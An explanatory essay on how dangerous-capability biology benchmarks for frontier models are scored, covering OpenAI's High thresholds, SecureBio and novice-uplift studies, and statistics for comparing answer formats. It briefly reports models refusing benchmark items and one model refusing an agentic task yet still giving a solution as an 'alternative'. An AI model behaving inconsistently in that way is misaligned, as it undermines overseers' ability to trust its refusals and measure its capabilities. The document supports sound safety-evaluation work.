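Under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model High in biology and chemistry if the model can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. Models rated High need safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, and lists four question-based tests for the High level.

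| Test | Format | Items | Threshold | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Multiple-response | 350 | 31% | 55.5% (Sol) |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Forced choice, four options | 60 | 80% | 84.1% (Terra), with refusals counted as right |
| ProtocolQA | Open-ended | 108 | 54% | 43.5% (Sol) |
| TroubleshootingBench | Open-ended | 156 | 36.4% | 48.0% (Sol) |

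ProtocolQA began as a multiple-choice part of LAB-Bench. Each item presents a published laboratory protocol with a serious error added, describes the failed result and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI turned 108 of these items into short-answer questions. Its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), on a model for life-science researchers, says the change makes the test "harder and more realistic than the multiple-choice version".

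The change of format may well have decided the result. Ho and Berg described LAB-Bench as largely saturated by mid-2025, with models scoring above human experts on most benchmarks of this kind. A year later, Sol was still 10.5 points below the threshold on the open-ended version. We would need one model's scores on the same 108 items in both formats to find out how much of this contrast comes from the answer options. We would also need the experts' scores in both formats, because options help people too. The open-ended format adds only limited realism because, as Ho and Berg point out, someone following a published protocol could look up the correct version.

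Results were above their thresholds on both tests with listed options and on one of the two open-ended tests, and OpenAI rated all three models High as a precaution. OpenAI adds in the card that two of the tests may be saturated and that laboratory studies with people might eventually change the conclusion.

OpenAI has given the same rating to models with quite different scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the models beat the average virologist on the virology test but missed the thresholds in the table for ProtocolQA and tacit knowledge. OpenAI still rated GPT-5's reasoning model High. It had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, and acted mainly to prepare the company for more capable versions. In June 2026, OpenAI also rated GPT-Rosalind-5.5 High, after the same two open-ended tests, a forced-choice test and a multiple-response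 test. The model did at least as well as the general model GPT-5.5 on all of these except the multiple-response test. OpenAI calls the thresholds indications and evidently doesn't apply them as a fixed rule.

### Which experts set the threshold

An expert baseline can be the score of an average expert, a very good one or a group. OpenAI's threshold for tacit knowledge is a *consensus* baseline, the score experts get when their most common response to each question is counted as their joint answer. The thresholds for the other three tests in the GPT-5.6 card are estimates of the *80th percentile*, the score that four in five experts don't exceed.

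The choice of baseline can reverse a result. The GPT-5 card reports that the 80th-percentile expert scored 63% on the tacit-knowledge test. Every model in that card scored higher, but none reached the consensus baseline of 80%. On ProtocolQA, the median expert scored 42%, so Sol's 43.5% would have passed a threshold set at the median. It is unclear what the 54% threshold represents, because the GPT-5 card calls it the consensus baseline and the GPT-5.6 card calls it the 80th percentile.

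Only nineteen scientists with doctorates and over a year of laboratory experience took ProtocolQA, and only twelve experts took TroubleshootingBench. If those twelve were a random sample of their profession, there would be a 7% chance (0.8¹²) that all of them scored below the profession's true 80th percentile. Sol's ProtocolQA score is also uncertain because it is based on 108 items. It has a standard error of 4.8 points and a 95% interval of about 34% to 53%, which ends just below the threshold.

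On the tacit-knowledge test, whether a model reaches the 80% threshold can depend on how the tester counts refusals. The earlier model GPT-5.4 scored 65% as marked, and 83.8% when OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as right. Leaving those replies out gives 65 / 81.2, or almost exactly 80%. Counting every refusal as right gives an upper limit on what the model knows, which is reasonable to use for ruling a capability out but is weaker evidence that the model has it.

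Thresholds can also change between cards. For the next level, Critical, OpenAI uses design tasks, one of which resembles a multiple-choice item. The model sees five candidate proteins and must identify those that bind to a target. Only one does, but the model isn't told how many to expect. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed 50% correct as the level of concern on this test. In July it used 30%, citing a survey of 20 experts and its own specialists' judgement. The chance rate depends on how the model guesses. A model that names one protein at random is right 20% of the time, while one that names a random non-empty set is exactly right 3% of the time. The 30% threshold is therefore much closer to chance for a model that assumes there is one right answer.

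### The Virology Capabilities Test

The virology test in OpenAI's cards comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risk. The test's usual form is called the *Virology Capabilities Test* (VCT). Virologists with doctorates wrote and reviewed the questions. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. As usual for multiple-response items, an answer is correct only if it selects exactly the right set of statements. According to SecureBio, the test covers practical methods with both harmless and harmful uses and leaves out overtly hazardous material.

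The baseline comes from 36 virologists, who could use the internet and answered only questions in their own specialities. Their mean score was 22.1%. The 78th percentile was 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded up to 31% to estimate the 80th percentile.

The specialists' score of 22% looks low largely because of exact-match marking. The table converts whole-question scores into accuracy on individual statements, assuming that a test-taker judges each statement independently and equally well.

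| Statements per question | Chance of guessing the exact set | Per-statement accuracy behind 22.1% | Per-statement accuracy behind 55.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 15 | 69% | 86% |
| 7 | 1 in 127 | 81% | 92% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,023 | 86% | 94% |

On seven-statement questions, an average expert might judge 81% of the statements correctly and Sol 92%. The comparison is fair in that both faced the same format. But the model's test score being two and a half times as high doesn't mean that it has two and a half times as much knowledge.

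The same questions also exist as ordinary multiple-choice items and as open-ended items marked with a rubric. Ho and Berg note that the multiple-response version was harder for models than either of the others. An open-ended test is therefore not always stricter, since a model can give a good answer that meets the rubric even if it would have misjudged one of eight statements in a multiple-response item. Before GPT-5, OpenAI's system cards reported a version with one correct option. OpenAI switched to the multiple-response version on SecureBio's recommendation, so virology scores from before and after the switch aren't comparable.

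Whether the VCT is saturated depends on what it is used for. Anthropic called it saturated in 2025 because models had passed the expert baseline. Ho and Berg objected that the best score then was only 43.8%. They are right that the test still had room to track progress, but a test that every new model passes no longer helps decide whether a model is above a threshold of 31%. OpenAI uses the word in roughly this threshold sense when it suggests that TroubleshootingBench may be saturated, although the best GPT-5.6 score there is only 48%.

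### SecureBio's open-ended test

SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and Human Pathogen Capabilities Test are modelled on the VCT and are also multiple-response. Its fourth knowledge test, World-Class Bio, has 96 open-ended questions on rare specialist knowledge. A grader marks each answer against a list of points it must and must not include. The table combines results for GPT-5.5 from April 2026 with SecureBio's strongest results for GPT-5.6 Sol, as OpenAI's card reports them.

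| Test | Format | GPT-5.5, before release | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Multiple-response | 52.0% | 53.5% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Multiple-response | 56.2% | 60.0% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Multiple-response | 64.7% | 68.4% |
| World-Class Bio | Open-ended | 53.2% | 68.3% |

The VCT shows little change between the two models, while the open-ended test shows a large gain. Part of that gain probably comes from the set-up, because the July card reports a score of 59.7% for GPT-5.5 on World-Class Bio, 6.5 points more than SecureBio measured in April. Measured from that higher score, the improvement is still about 9 points. We can't attribute the larger gain on the open-ended test to its format, because it also covers different subjects from the VCT.

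Models can also rank differently on these tests. In SecureBio's results for the GPT-5 card, Grok 4 had the highest score of five models on molecular biology, at 51.7%, and the lowest on World-Class Bio, at 37.4%.

SecureBio reported GPT-5.5's VCT score as 52.0% ± 0.3%. That margin is too small to include the uncertainty from the choice of questions, since 322 questions give a standard error of 2.8 points. It presumably reflects only how much the score varied when SecureBio repeated the test. The GPT-5 card similarly warns that its own intervals capture the variation between attempts at the same problems but not all the variation between problems.

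Refusals make models harder to compare. SecureBio reports a *refusal-corrected* score, which excludes the questions a model declined. Claude Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the human-pathogen test by this measure, but it had refused over 90% of the questions, and those it answered may have been easier. In SecureBio's tests of models working as agents, GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task but then gave a partly or fully correct solution as an "alternative". A grader that stops at the refusal would record no capability in such a case.

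SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that Sol outscored every human expert on all four knowledge tests. It also says that human input was still necessary when specialists worked with the model, because the model's judgement and perspective were limited.

### The same questions in both formats

A benchmark from the research organisation RAND comes closer than the comparisons above to isolating the effect of the options. For *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) wrote 61 questions about which software suits a biological task. They put each question to seven models with and without a list of 53 tools. The models could search the web and answered every question three times.

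On the 32 questions about what a tool does, six of the seven models scored above 80% with the list. All seven scored slightly lower without it, though many stayed close to 80%. On the other 29 questions, which describe a design scenario, scores were lower in both formats, and again generally higher with the list.

Guessing can't explain the difference. If one tool on the list is right, a random choice succeeds 1 time in 53, so a model that knows 80% of the answers would gain only 0.4 points by guessing the rest. The list could still help in other ways, for example by giving the model names to search for. But with the list, a model had to pick a tool that the answer key accepted, whereas an open answer could also earn credit for a suitable tool that wasn't listed. This difference in marking makes the open-ended version easier and could hide part of the list's effect.

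With 32 questions, the standard error of an 80% score is about 7 points, so a slight difference in any one model could be chance. A difference in the same direction across seven models is somewhat stronger evidence, but less than it appears, because they all answered the same questions. Refusals also lowered some scores, especially on the scenarios.

The small difference is useful for a threshold judgement because it suggests that these models could name a suitable tool for many tasks without seeing candidates first, as they would have to for a user who doesn't know what tools exist. But choosing a tool is only a first step. When Lee and colleagues had the models operate two such tools, the models often succeeded, but not reliably, and their success varied with the protein involved.

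### When a low score is meant to show ignorance

Ho and Berg think low scores on these benchmarks are easier to interpret than high ones. In their view, a model that does poorly probably adds little risk, while a good result is highly ambiguous because the tests leave out so much of the real work. Their reading of low scores is sensible if the format gave the model a fair chance to show what it knows.

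Developers sometimes need to show that a model lacks certain knowledge, for instance after removing dangerous texts from its training data or training it to forget them. A common test is the *Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy* (WMDP), whose multiple-choice questions include 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. Ho and Berg find that many of its questions resemble a science quiz more than practical work. They suggest that this may be because its makers designed it for research on making models "unlearn" hazardous information.

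Suppose that a model scores 25% by letter scoring on the 1,273 biology items, each with four options. The 95% interval is about 22.6% to 27.4%. Under the knows-or-guesses model, even the upper end would mean that the model knows only (0.274 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 3%, of the answers, so the score appears to be strong evidence that the model lacks the knowledge tested.

A model that answers A to every question scores 25% on a four-option test with a balanced answer key, however much it knows. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, a partly trained model scored at chance on lettered MMLU questions but did better when scored on the text of the answers. Training a model to forget could produce the same pattern if it damages the model's ability to connect letters with options or teaches it to avoid the subject. The confidence interval accounts for the number of questions but not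 for either of these problems.

A control test can detect whether the answer format is causing a model's low score. The tester gives the model harmless biology questions in the same format, at a level where it should do well. If it scores at chance on these too, its letter score can't show what it knows. If it does well, the tester can check how its WMDP answers are spread over the letters, since a model that keeps picking the same letter, but only on hazardous subjects, may have learned to avoid those subjects.

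The tester should then test for the knowledge without answer letters, using string scoring on the questions that make sense without their answer options. The tester can also check open-ended answers, counting refusals separately.

A test can also overstate what a model knows. If a model still scores 35% after dangerous texts are removed from its training data, it may have kept some of the knowledge, or it may be using clues in the options. An options-only check can separate the two if the tester sets aside the items that the model answers correctly without the question in every rotation of the options. A claim of ignorance is convincing when all three of these conditions hold: the model's letter choices are near chance on the remaining items, it does no better when it completes the stems, and it does well on the control.

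### What novices achieved with the models

OpenAI defines High in terms of help for novices, but all the scores above come from models working alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave some of the same tests to people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten participants without a scientific background took the written tests, alternating between tasks with several language models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 participants, who had technical backgrounds, did longer computer-based tasks, usually one each.

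On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while the experts in this study averaged 22.2%. On the human-pathogen test, novices scored 10.4% with the internet and 41.3% with models, while experts averaged 31.0%. In molecular biology, experts still scored higher than novices with models, at 32.5% against 25.3%.

Accuracy was about 5% for novices without models and just over 17% for novices with them, or roughly three and a half times as high. The "4.16 times as accurate" in the paper's headline is an odds ratio. The comparison with experts also needs care, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had "ample time", with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

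These results partly support the use of question tests, since models that score well on the VCT helped novices score well on it. But a model's score was a poor guide to how well novices scored with its help. On the molecular-biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices who could consult models. On LAB-Bench, the figures were 60.5% and 42.2%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants often used the models poorly, sometimes by relying on them too little. If so, the gap could narrow as people gain experience, and a threshold based on what novices achieve today would soon be out of date.

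Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, was an exception. Novices with models scored 27.8% on it, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the value of working with a model on less structured, open-ended tasks, but they list the exam as single-choice. Another explanation is that a few participants found its questions online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on it early.

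The format may also have made the novices' work easier than it would be outside a test. Every participant received a well-posed question, and the multiple-response tests also included a list of statements to check. Participants could pass all of this to a model. Someone with a failed experiment has to notice what went wrong and describe it before a model can help. The open-ended tests don't include a list of statements, but they still describe the problem for the participant.

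The study took place entirely on computers, so it didn't test manual skill. Ho and Berg think laboratory trials are probably needed for that, but they expect those trials to have biases of their own. A trial could overstate the help a model gives by supplying equipment that a real attacker would struggle to obtain, or understate it if participants have less time and motivation than a real attacker would.

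## Deciding whether a threshold is crossed when formats disagree

When a model has several scores on the same questions, someone has to decide which one to compare with the threshold. Suppose a developer has 200 four-option items on failed laboratory experiments, with each letter correct on 50 of them. Experts who saw the options averaged 60%, which the developer uses as its threshold. All numbers in this example are invented.

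| Measurement | Right out of 200 | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter scoring | 142 | 71% | 65–77% |
| Letter scoring with prior correction | 144 | 72% | 66–78% |
| Options only, stem hidden | 66 | 33% | 26–40% |
| Open-ended | 108 | 54% | 47–61% |

Someone who wants safeguards can quote the 72%, and someone who wants a quick release can quote the 54%. A fixed procedure removes most of that freedom:

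1. State the claim, which is either that the model has the capability or that it lacks it.
2. Choose the answer format closest to the use that matters.
3. Write down the formats, corrections and grading rules before seeing any results, along with the scores that would support each verdict.
4. Run the checks for cues in the options, letter preferences, extraction errors, grader errors and refusals.
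5. Compute intervals.
6. Compare the model with people who answered the same items in the same format.

### Presence and absence need different evidence

Failing to prove that a model has a capability doesn't prove that it lacks it. The two claims are also vulnerable to different errors.

| Source of error | Effect | Verdict it can wrongly produce |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing, recognition or cues in the options | Score too high | Capability present |
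| Lenient grader, or the best of many formats | Score too high | Capability present |
| Experts with too little time or motivation | Threshold too low | Capability present |
| Uncorrected preference for a letter or for "yes" | Score usually too low | Capability absent |
| Failed extraction, cut-off replies or refusals | Score too low | Capability absent |
| Strict grader, or a key without synonyms | Score too low | Capability absent |
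| Experts saw the options and the model didn't | Threshold too high | Capability absent |

A high forced-choice score is therefore weak evidence that a model has a capability. A low score is good evidence that the model lacks it, but only if the tester has first ruled out errors that make scores too low. These errors can be large: Gringras found that a bug in an extraction program had created a false gap of 48 points, and discovered it only by reading the replies next to their scores.

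In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability. In their example, novices with a science degree score 60% on a multiple-choice test. A score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill, because picking an option is much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A score of 60% or above would be only minor evidence that the model has the skill.

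This rule, like Ho and Berg's view of low scores, assumes that the model had a fair chance to answer. A model that could get 72% right but refuses a fifth of the items at random scores 58%, and under the rule that score would count as strong evidence that the model lacks the capability. The standard partly guards against this mistake by asking developers to disclose refusals and describe how they tried to draw out the model's best performance.

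### Matching the format to the claim

"Troubleshooting capability" is too vague to determine which format to use. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends specifying the harmful outcome, the person who might cause it, what that person already has, and the obstacle the model would remove. A trained virologist with four possible explanations for a failed experiment needs help choosing between them, which resembles a forced-choice test. The open-ended format is closer to the needs of a novice who has no idea what went wrong and relies on the model to come up with the explanation.

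Suppose the developer is worried about the novice. The plan could then contain two rules:

- The test rules the capability out if the whole interval for the corrected forced-choice score lies below the experts' 60% and the checks find no serious under-measurement.
- The test rules expert-level answers in if the model's open-ended score is above the experts' open-ended score, and the interval for the difference excludes zero.

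Results that fall between these two conditions support neither verdict. Stating this in advance is better than using a single cut-off for both verdicts.

*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) labels 28 of its 40 comparisons between prompts as planned, because the researchers had fixed them in writing before running the main set of questions. They added some of these in an amendment dated a day after the original plan. The study labels the other 12 exploratory. A tester can likewise change a plan after a pilot run, provided the change is dated and comes before the main results.

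### How much the 71% establishes

The interval for the letter score comes from the usual formula, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting with every result:

0.71 ± 1.96 × √(0.71 × 0.29 / 200) = 0.71 ± 0.063

The whole interval is above 60%. Correcting for chance gives 0.61 for the model and 0.47 for the experts. The correction doesn't change which is ahead, because both answered four-option questions.

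The experts' score is uncertain too. If it is the mean of 12 people whose individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, its standard error is 10/√12, or 2.9 points. Combining this with the model's standard error of 3.2 points gives a standard error of about 4.3 points for the difference, so the model's 11-point lead has an interval of about 3 to 19 points.

These calculations treat the items as a random sample of similar questions. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a particular benchmark from accuracy on the wider range of questions it represents. A threshold concerns the wider ability, so the score needs an interval. The score on these 200 items alone has no sampling error, because letter scoring would return the same 142 right answers every time.

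The confidence interval also has to allow for related items. Miller found that standard errors on one reading test tripled after he accounted for several questions sharing a passage. If the developer wrote four questions about each of 50 experiments, and the model always got all four right or all four wrong, the standard error would double. The interval would then run from 58% to 84% and no longer exclude a score of 60%.

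Letter preferences matter little here, since prior correction added only one point, but the order of the options might still matter. As Ok and colleagues proved, accuracy can't differ between two rotations by more than the flip rate, so a flip rate below 11% would mean that no rotation could bring the score down to 60%.

The options-only score is more troubling because it is 8 points above chance, and the balanced answer key means that a preference for one letter can't explain it. In the worst case, better distractors would have forced the model to guess on every item it can solve from cues. Its score would then fall by 8 points to 63%, with an interval of 56% to 70%. This is a pessimistic limit, not a corrected score, but the test can't rule out that cues account for much of the lead. The experts may have used the same cues, which is another reason to give them the options-only version.

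### Experts in the same format

The model's open-ended score of 54% cannot be fairly compared with the experts' 60%, which includes whatever they gained from being able to recognise answers among the options, while the model had to produce its own. Even a fair comparison would not settle whether the model reaches expert level, since its interval extends to 61%.

A rough calculation suggests that the model might be ahead of the experts. Under the knows-or-guesses model, the experts' chance-corrected score of 0.47 implies they would get only 47% right without the answer options. But plausible distractors may have misled them on questions they could have answered unaided, in which case their open-ended score would be higher. A new measurement is needed to settle whether the model is ahead.

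Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, say that people and models should have the same instructions, response format and access to tools. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) adds that researchers should test people on the exact items and wordings rather than assume they would do well. For conditions to be equal, people and models must see the same information and be marked by the same rule. Their answers don't have to be read in the same way, since letter probabilities can't be read from people.

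An expert who has seen an item's options can't give a fresh open answer to it. The developer could have half the experts answer items 1 to 100 without options and items 101 to 200 with them, while the other half do the reverse. This would give both formats a human baseline on all 200 items. The grader should mark the experts' open answers together with the model's, without knowing which are which.

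Until the developer has that second baseline, the data support these verdicts:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The model is better than the experts at picking the right option | Supported, if the items are independent |
| The model lacks the knowledge that the test covers | Contradicted, because it wrote right answers to over half the items |
| The model is below expert level | Unsupported, because it is ahead in the only format they share |
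| The model explains failed experiments unaided as well as experts do | Untested |
| The model would help a novice succeed in the laboratory | Weak support, because nobody in the test did any laboratory work |

Whether safeguards should apply depends on where the policy places the burden of proof. They apply if the policy requires them whenever the developer can't rule the capability out, as with Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4. Ho and Berg considered that decision largely justified, although they found no strong evidence that models enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. If the policy requires proof that the model has the capability, the same results would not yet be enough to require safeguards.

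### Knowledge the model has, or answers a user gets

Better measurement won't settle every disagreement about which score should count. Some evaluators want to measure everything the model knows, even if it doesn't normally show it, so they favour corrected scores, or the score from the model's best format, as an upper bound. Users often find better ways to prompt a model after its release, and anyone with an open model's weights can retrain it. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which prompting techniques and tools raised benchmark scores by as much as using a considerably larger model would.

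Others want to measure the answers people actually receive. They favour generated and open-ended answers because ordinary users don't see corrected letter probabilities. Burnell and colleagues argue for testing the whole system, including its tools, because a score for the model alone is less and less informative about how the product performs. They also consider it essential to test a system on real tasks before it goes into use.

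*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, accepts both aims. It allows testers to tailor prompts to each model to find the limit of its ability, provided they record each change and its effect. It also warns that tailoring can overfit, making the model look more capable than it is.

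Part of the dispute comes from treating two kinds of help as one. Prior correction, better prompts and ways around refusals bring out capability the model already has, and a determined user might be able to do the same. A list of options gives the model the right answer among three wrong ones, which a user can do only with a good shortlist. For the novice in the invented case, the relevant upper bound is therefore the best open-ended score a persistent user could get, which may be well above the 54%. If 20 of the 92 failures were refusals, for example, the bound could be as high as 64%.

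The 72% is still useful for ruling a capability out, because options usually make a test easier, though not always. Gringras also used questions that tempt a model to agree with the user's opinion, and models resisted 19.6 points more often when the questions were open-ended. The best model also changed, from GPT-5.2 with options to Claude Opus 4.6 without them. A tester should run both formats before treating the forced-choice score as an upper bound.

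High scores in several formats are better evidence of a capability than a high score in one. Burnell and colleagues recommend varied formats because the quirks of a task can raise or lower scores for people as well as models.

### Choosing a format without inflating the score

Choosing the model's best format after seeing the scores favours lucky results. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 60% in each of eight formats. With 200 items, each score has a standard error of 3.5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the eight scores will be about 65% on average, so a model level with the experts will appear to be 5 points ahead. Using the same items in every format makes the errors correlated, which reduces the inflation, but with a correlation of 0.5 it is still about 3.5 points.

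The remedy is to choose the format on items that are not used for the score. The tester could try all eight formats on 50 items, pick the best one and report its score on the other 150. Scoring fewer items widens the interval at 71% from ±6.3 to ±7.3 points. To use every item, the tester can choose a format on the first 100 items and score it on the second 100, then do the reverse and average the two scores. The tester could also choose the format on similar questions from another source, which would leave all 200 items for the measurement.

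Counting an item as right if the model answers it correctly in any format is much worse. A model that answers at random, independently in each of four forced-choice formats, would be right at least once on 68% of the items.

Selecting the highest score does little harm when the claim is that a model lacks the capability. If even the highest of eight scores is clearly below the threshold, the inflation from selecting it only makes the test more cautious.

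Testers can also show how much the result depends on their choices, since a conclusion that holds in nearly every reasonable analysis deserves more trust than one that needs a particular combination of choices. Gringras analysed the main data in 18 ways, varying the benchmarks, the models and the treatment of unreadable replies. In all 18, safety scores fell significantly when a set-up split each question into parts. Another set-up had a second copy of the model criticise the answer, and its apparent benefit was significant in only 74% of a wider set of 384 analyses.

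### Testing a difference on the same items

Comparing two separate intervals is an inefficient way to tell whether two formats give different results, because it ignores that both formats use the same items. The tester should count the items on which the two formats agree. The counts for the invented case are as follows.

| | Open-ended right | Open-ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Letter scoring right | 98 | 44 |
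| Letter scoring wrong | 10 | 48 |

The 98 items that the model got right both times and the 48 it got wrong both times can't show which format gives higher scores. *McNemar's test* therefore uses only the 54 *discordant* items, on which the results differ. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) applies it to two scoring methods for the same model. With b items right only in the first format and c right only in the second,

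χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (34 − 1)² / 54 = 20.2

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is a very poor explanation for the gap. The size of the gap matters more for the decision. It is (44 − 10)/200, or 17 points, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(54 − 34²/200) / 200 = 0.035,

where n is the number of items. The 95% interval is therefore 10 to 24 points. Treating the two runs as unrelated would have widened it to 8 to 26.

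When there are few discordant items, an exact version of the test based on coin-toss probabilities is safer. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, uses the exact version when there are fewer than 25 discordant items. Suppose prior correction turned 7 wrong answers right and 5 right answers wrong. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.77, so there is no evidence that the correction changed the model's accuracy.

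This doesn't show that the two scores are equivalent. To test equivalence, Gringras set a margin of 2 points in advance and required the difference to lie within it. A common check is whether the 90% interval for the difference fits inside the margin. For the prior correction, that interval runs from about −2 to +4 points, so 200 items are too few to establish equivalence within 2 points.

Some answers change even when the format stays the same. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed problems in one run and 8 in a retest with the same prompt, but gave the same verdict on only 11 of the 18. A tester who reads generated answers should therefore repeat each format, average the results for each item, and compute the standard error from each item's difference in averages between formats, rather than use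 McNemar's test, which doesn't apply to averages.

Comparing four formats in pairs takes six tests, which makes a false alarm more likely. The *Holm adjustment* corrects for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by six, the next by five and so on, without letting any adjusted value fall below the one before it. A significant result shows only that the formats differ for this model, not which of them measures the capability better.

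### Near the ceiling

A test becomes less able to distinguish models when they answer most questions correctly. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) ran no paired test when two models differed on fewer than five questions. Even five differences are too few for significance at the 5% level, because the exact two-sided p-value is 2 × 0.5⁵, or 0.06, when all five favour the same model. Significance requires at least six differences, which give a p-value of 0.03 if they all favour the same model.

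The usual formula for the interval also fails here, because it gives an upper end above 100% for 198 right answers out of 200. The *Wilson interval*, which stays within the possible range, runs from 96.4% to 99.7%.

If experts score 97%, even a perfect model can beat them by only 3 points, and mistakes in the answer key could account for that difference. The tester should first have specialists read every item that the model or the experts got wrong. An open-ended or multiple-response version of the test may then leave more room for differences, if the experts take it too. Otherwise, the developer needs harder items, selected by people or by models other than the one being tested.

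An easy test can still help rule out a capability. If a model does badly on questions nearly every expert can answer, and the checks find no fault in the measurement, it probably lacks the capability. A near-perfect score does little to show that the model has the capability, so the developer needs another test.

### What to report

- The claim, the person or use it concerns, and whether the policy requires proof of presence or proof of absence
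- The number of items, how many are related, and how the tester selected them
- Every format tried, including those left out of the main result, and what the model saw in each
- The rule for reading the answer, any prior correction, and the items used to estimate it
- The date of the plan, the scores that would have changed the verdict, and any later changes
- Raw and chance-corrected scores with 95% intervals, and the paired difference between formats
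- The options-only score, the flip rate, and the numbers of refusals, unreadable replies and cut-off replies
- The grader, and how often it agreed with people on a random sample of answers
- The experts' number, qualifications, time, tools and answer format, with an interval for their score
- The verdict on each claim, including the claims that the test leaves open
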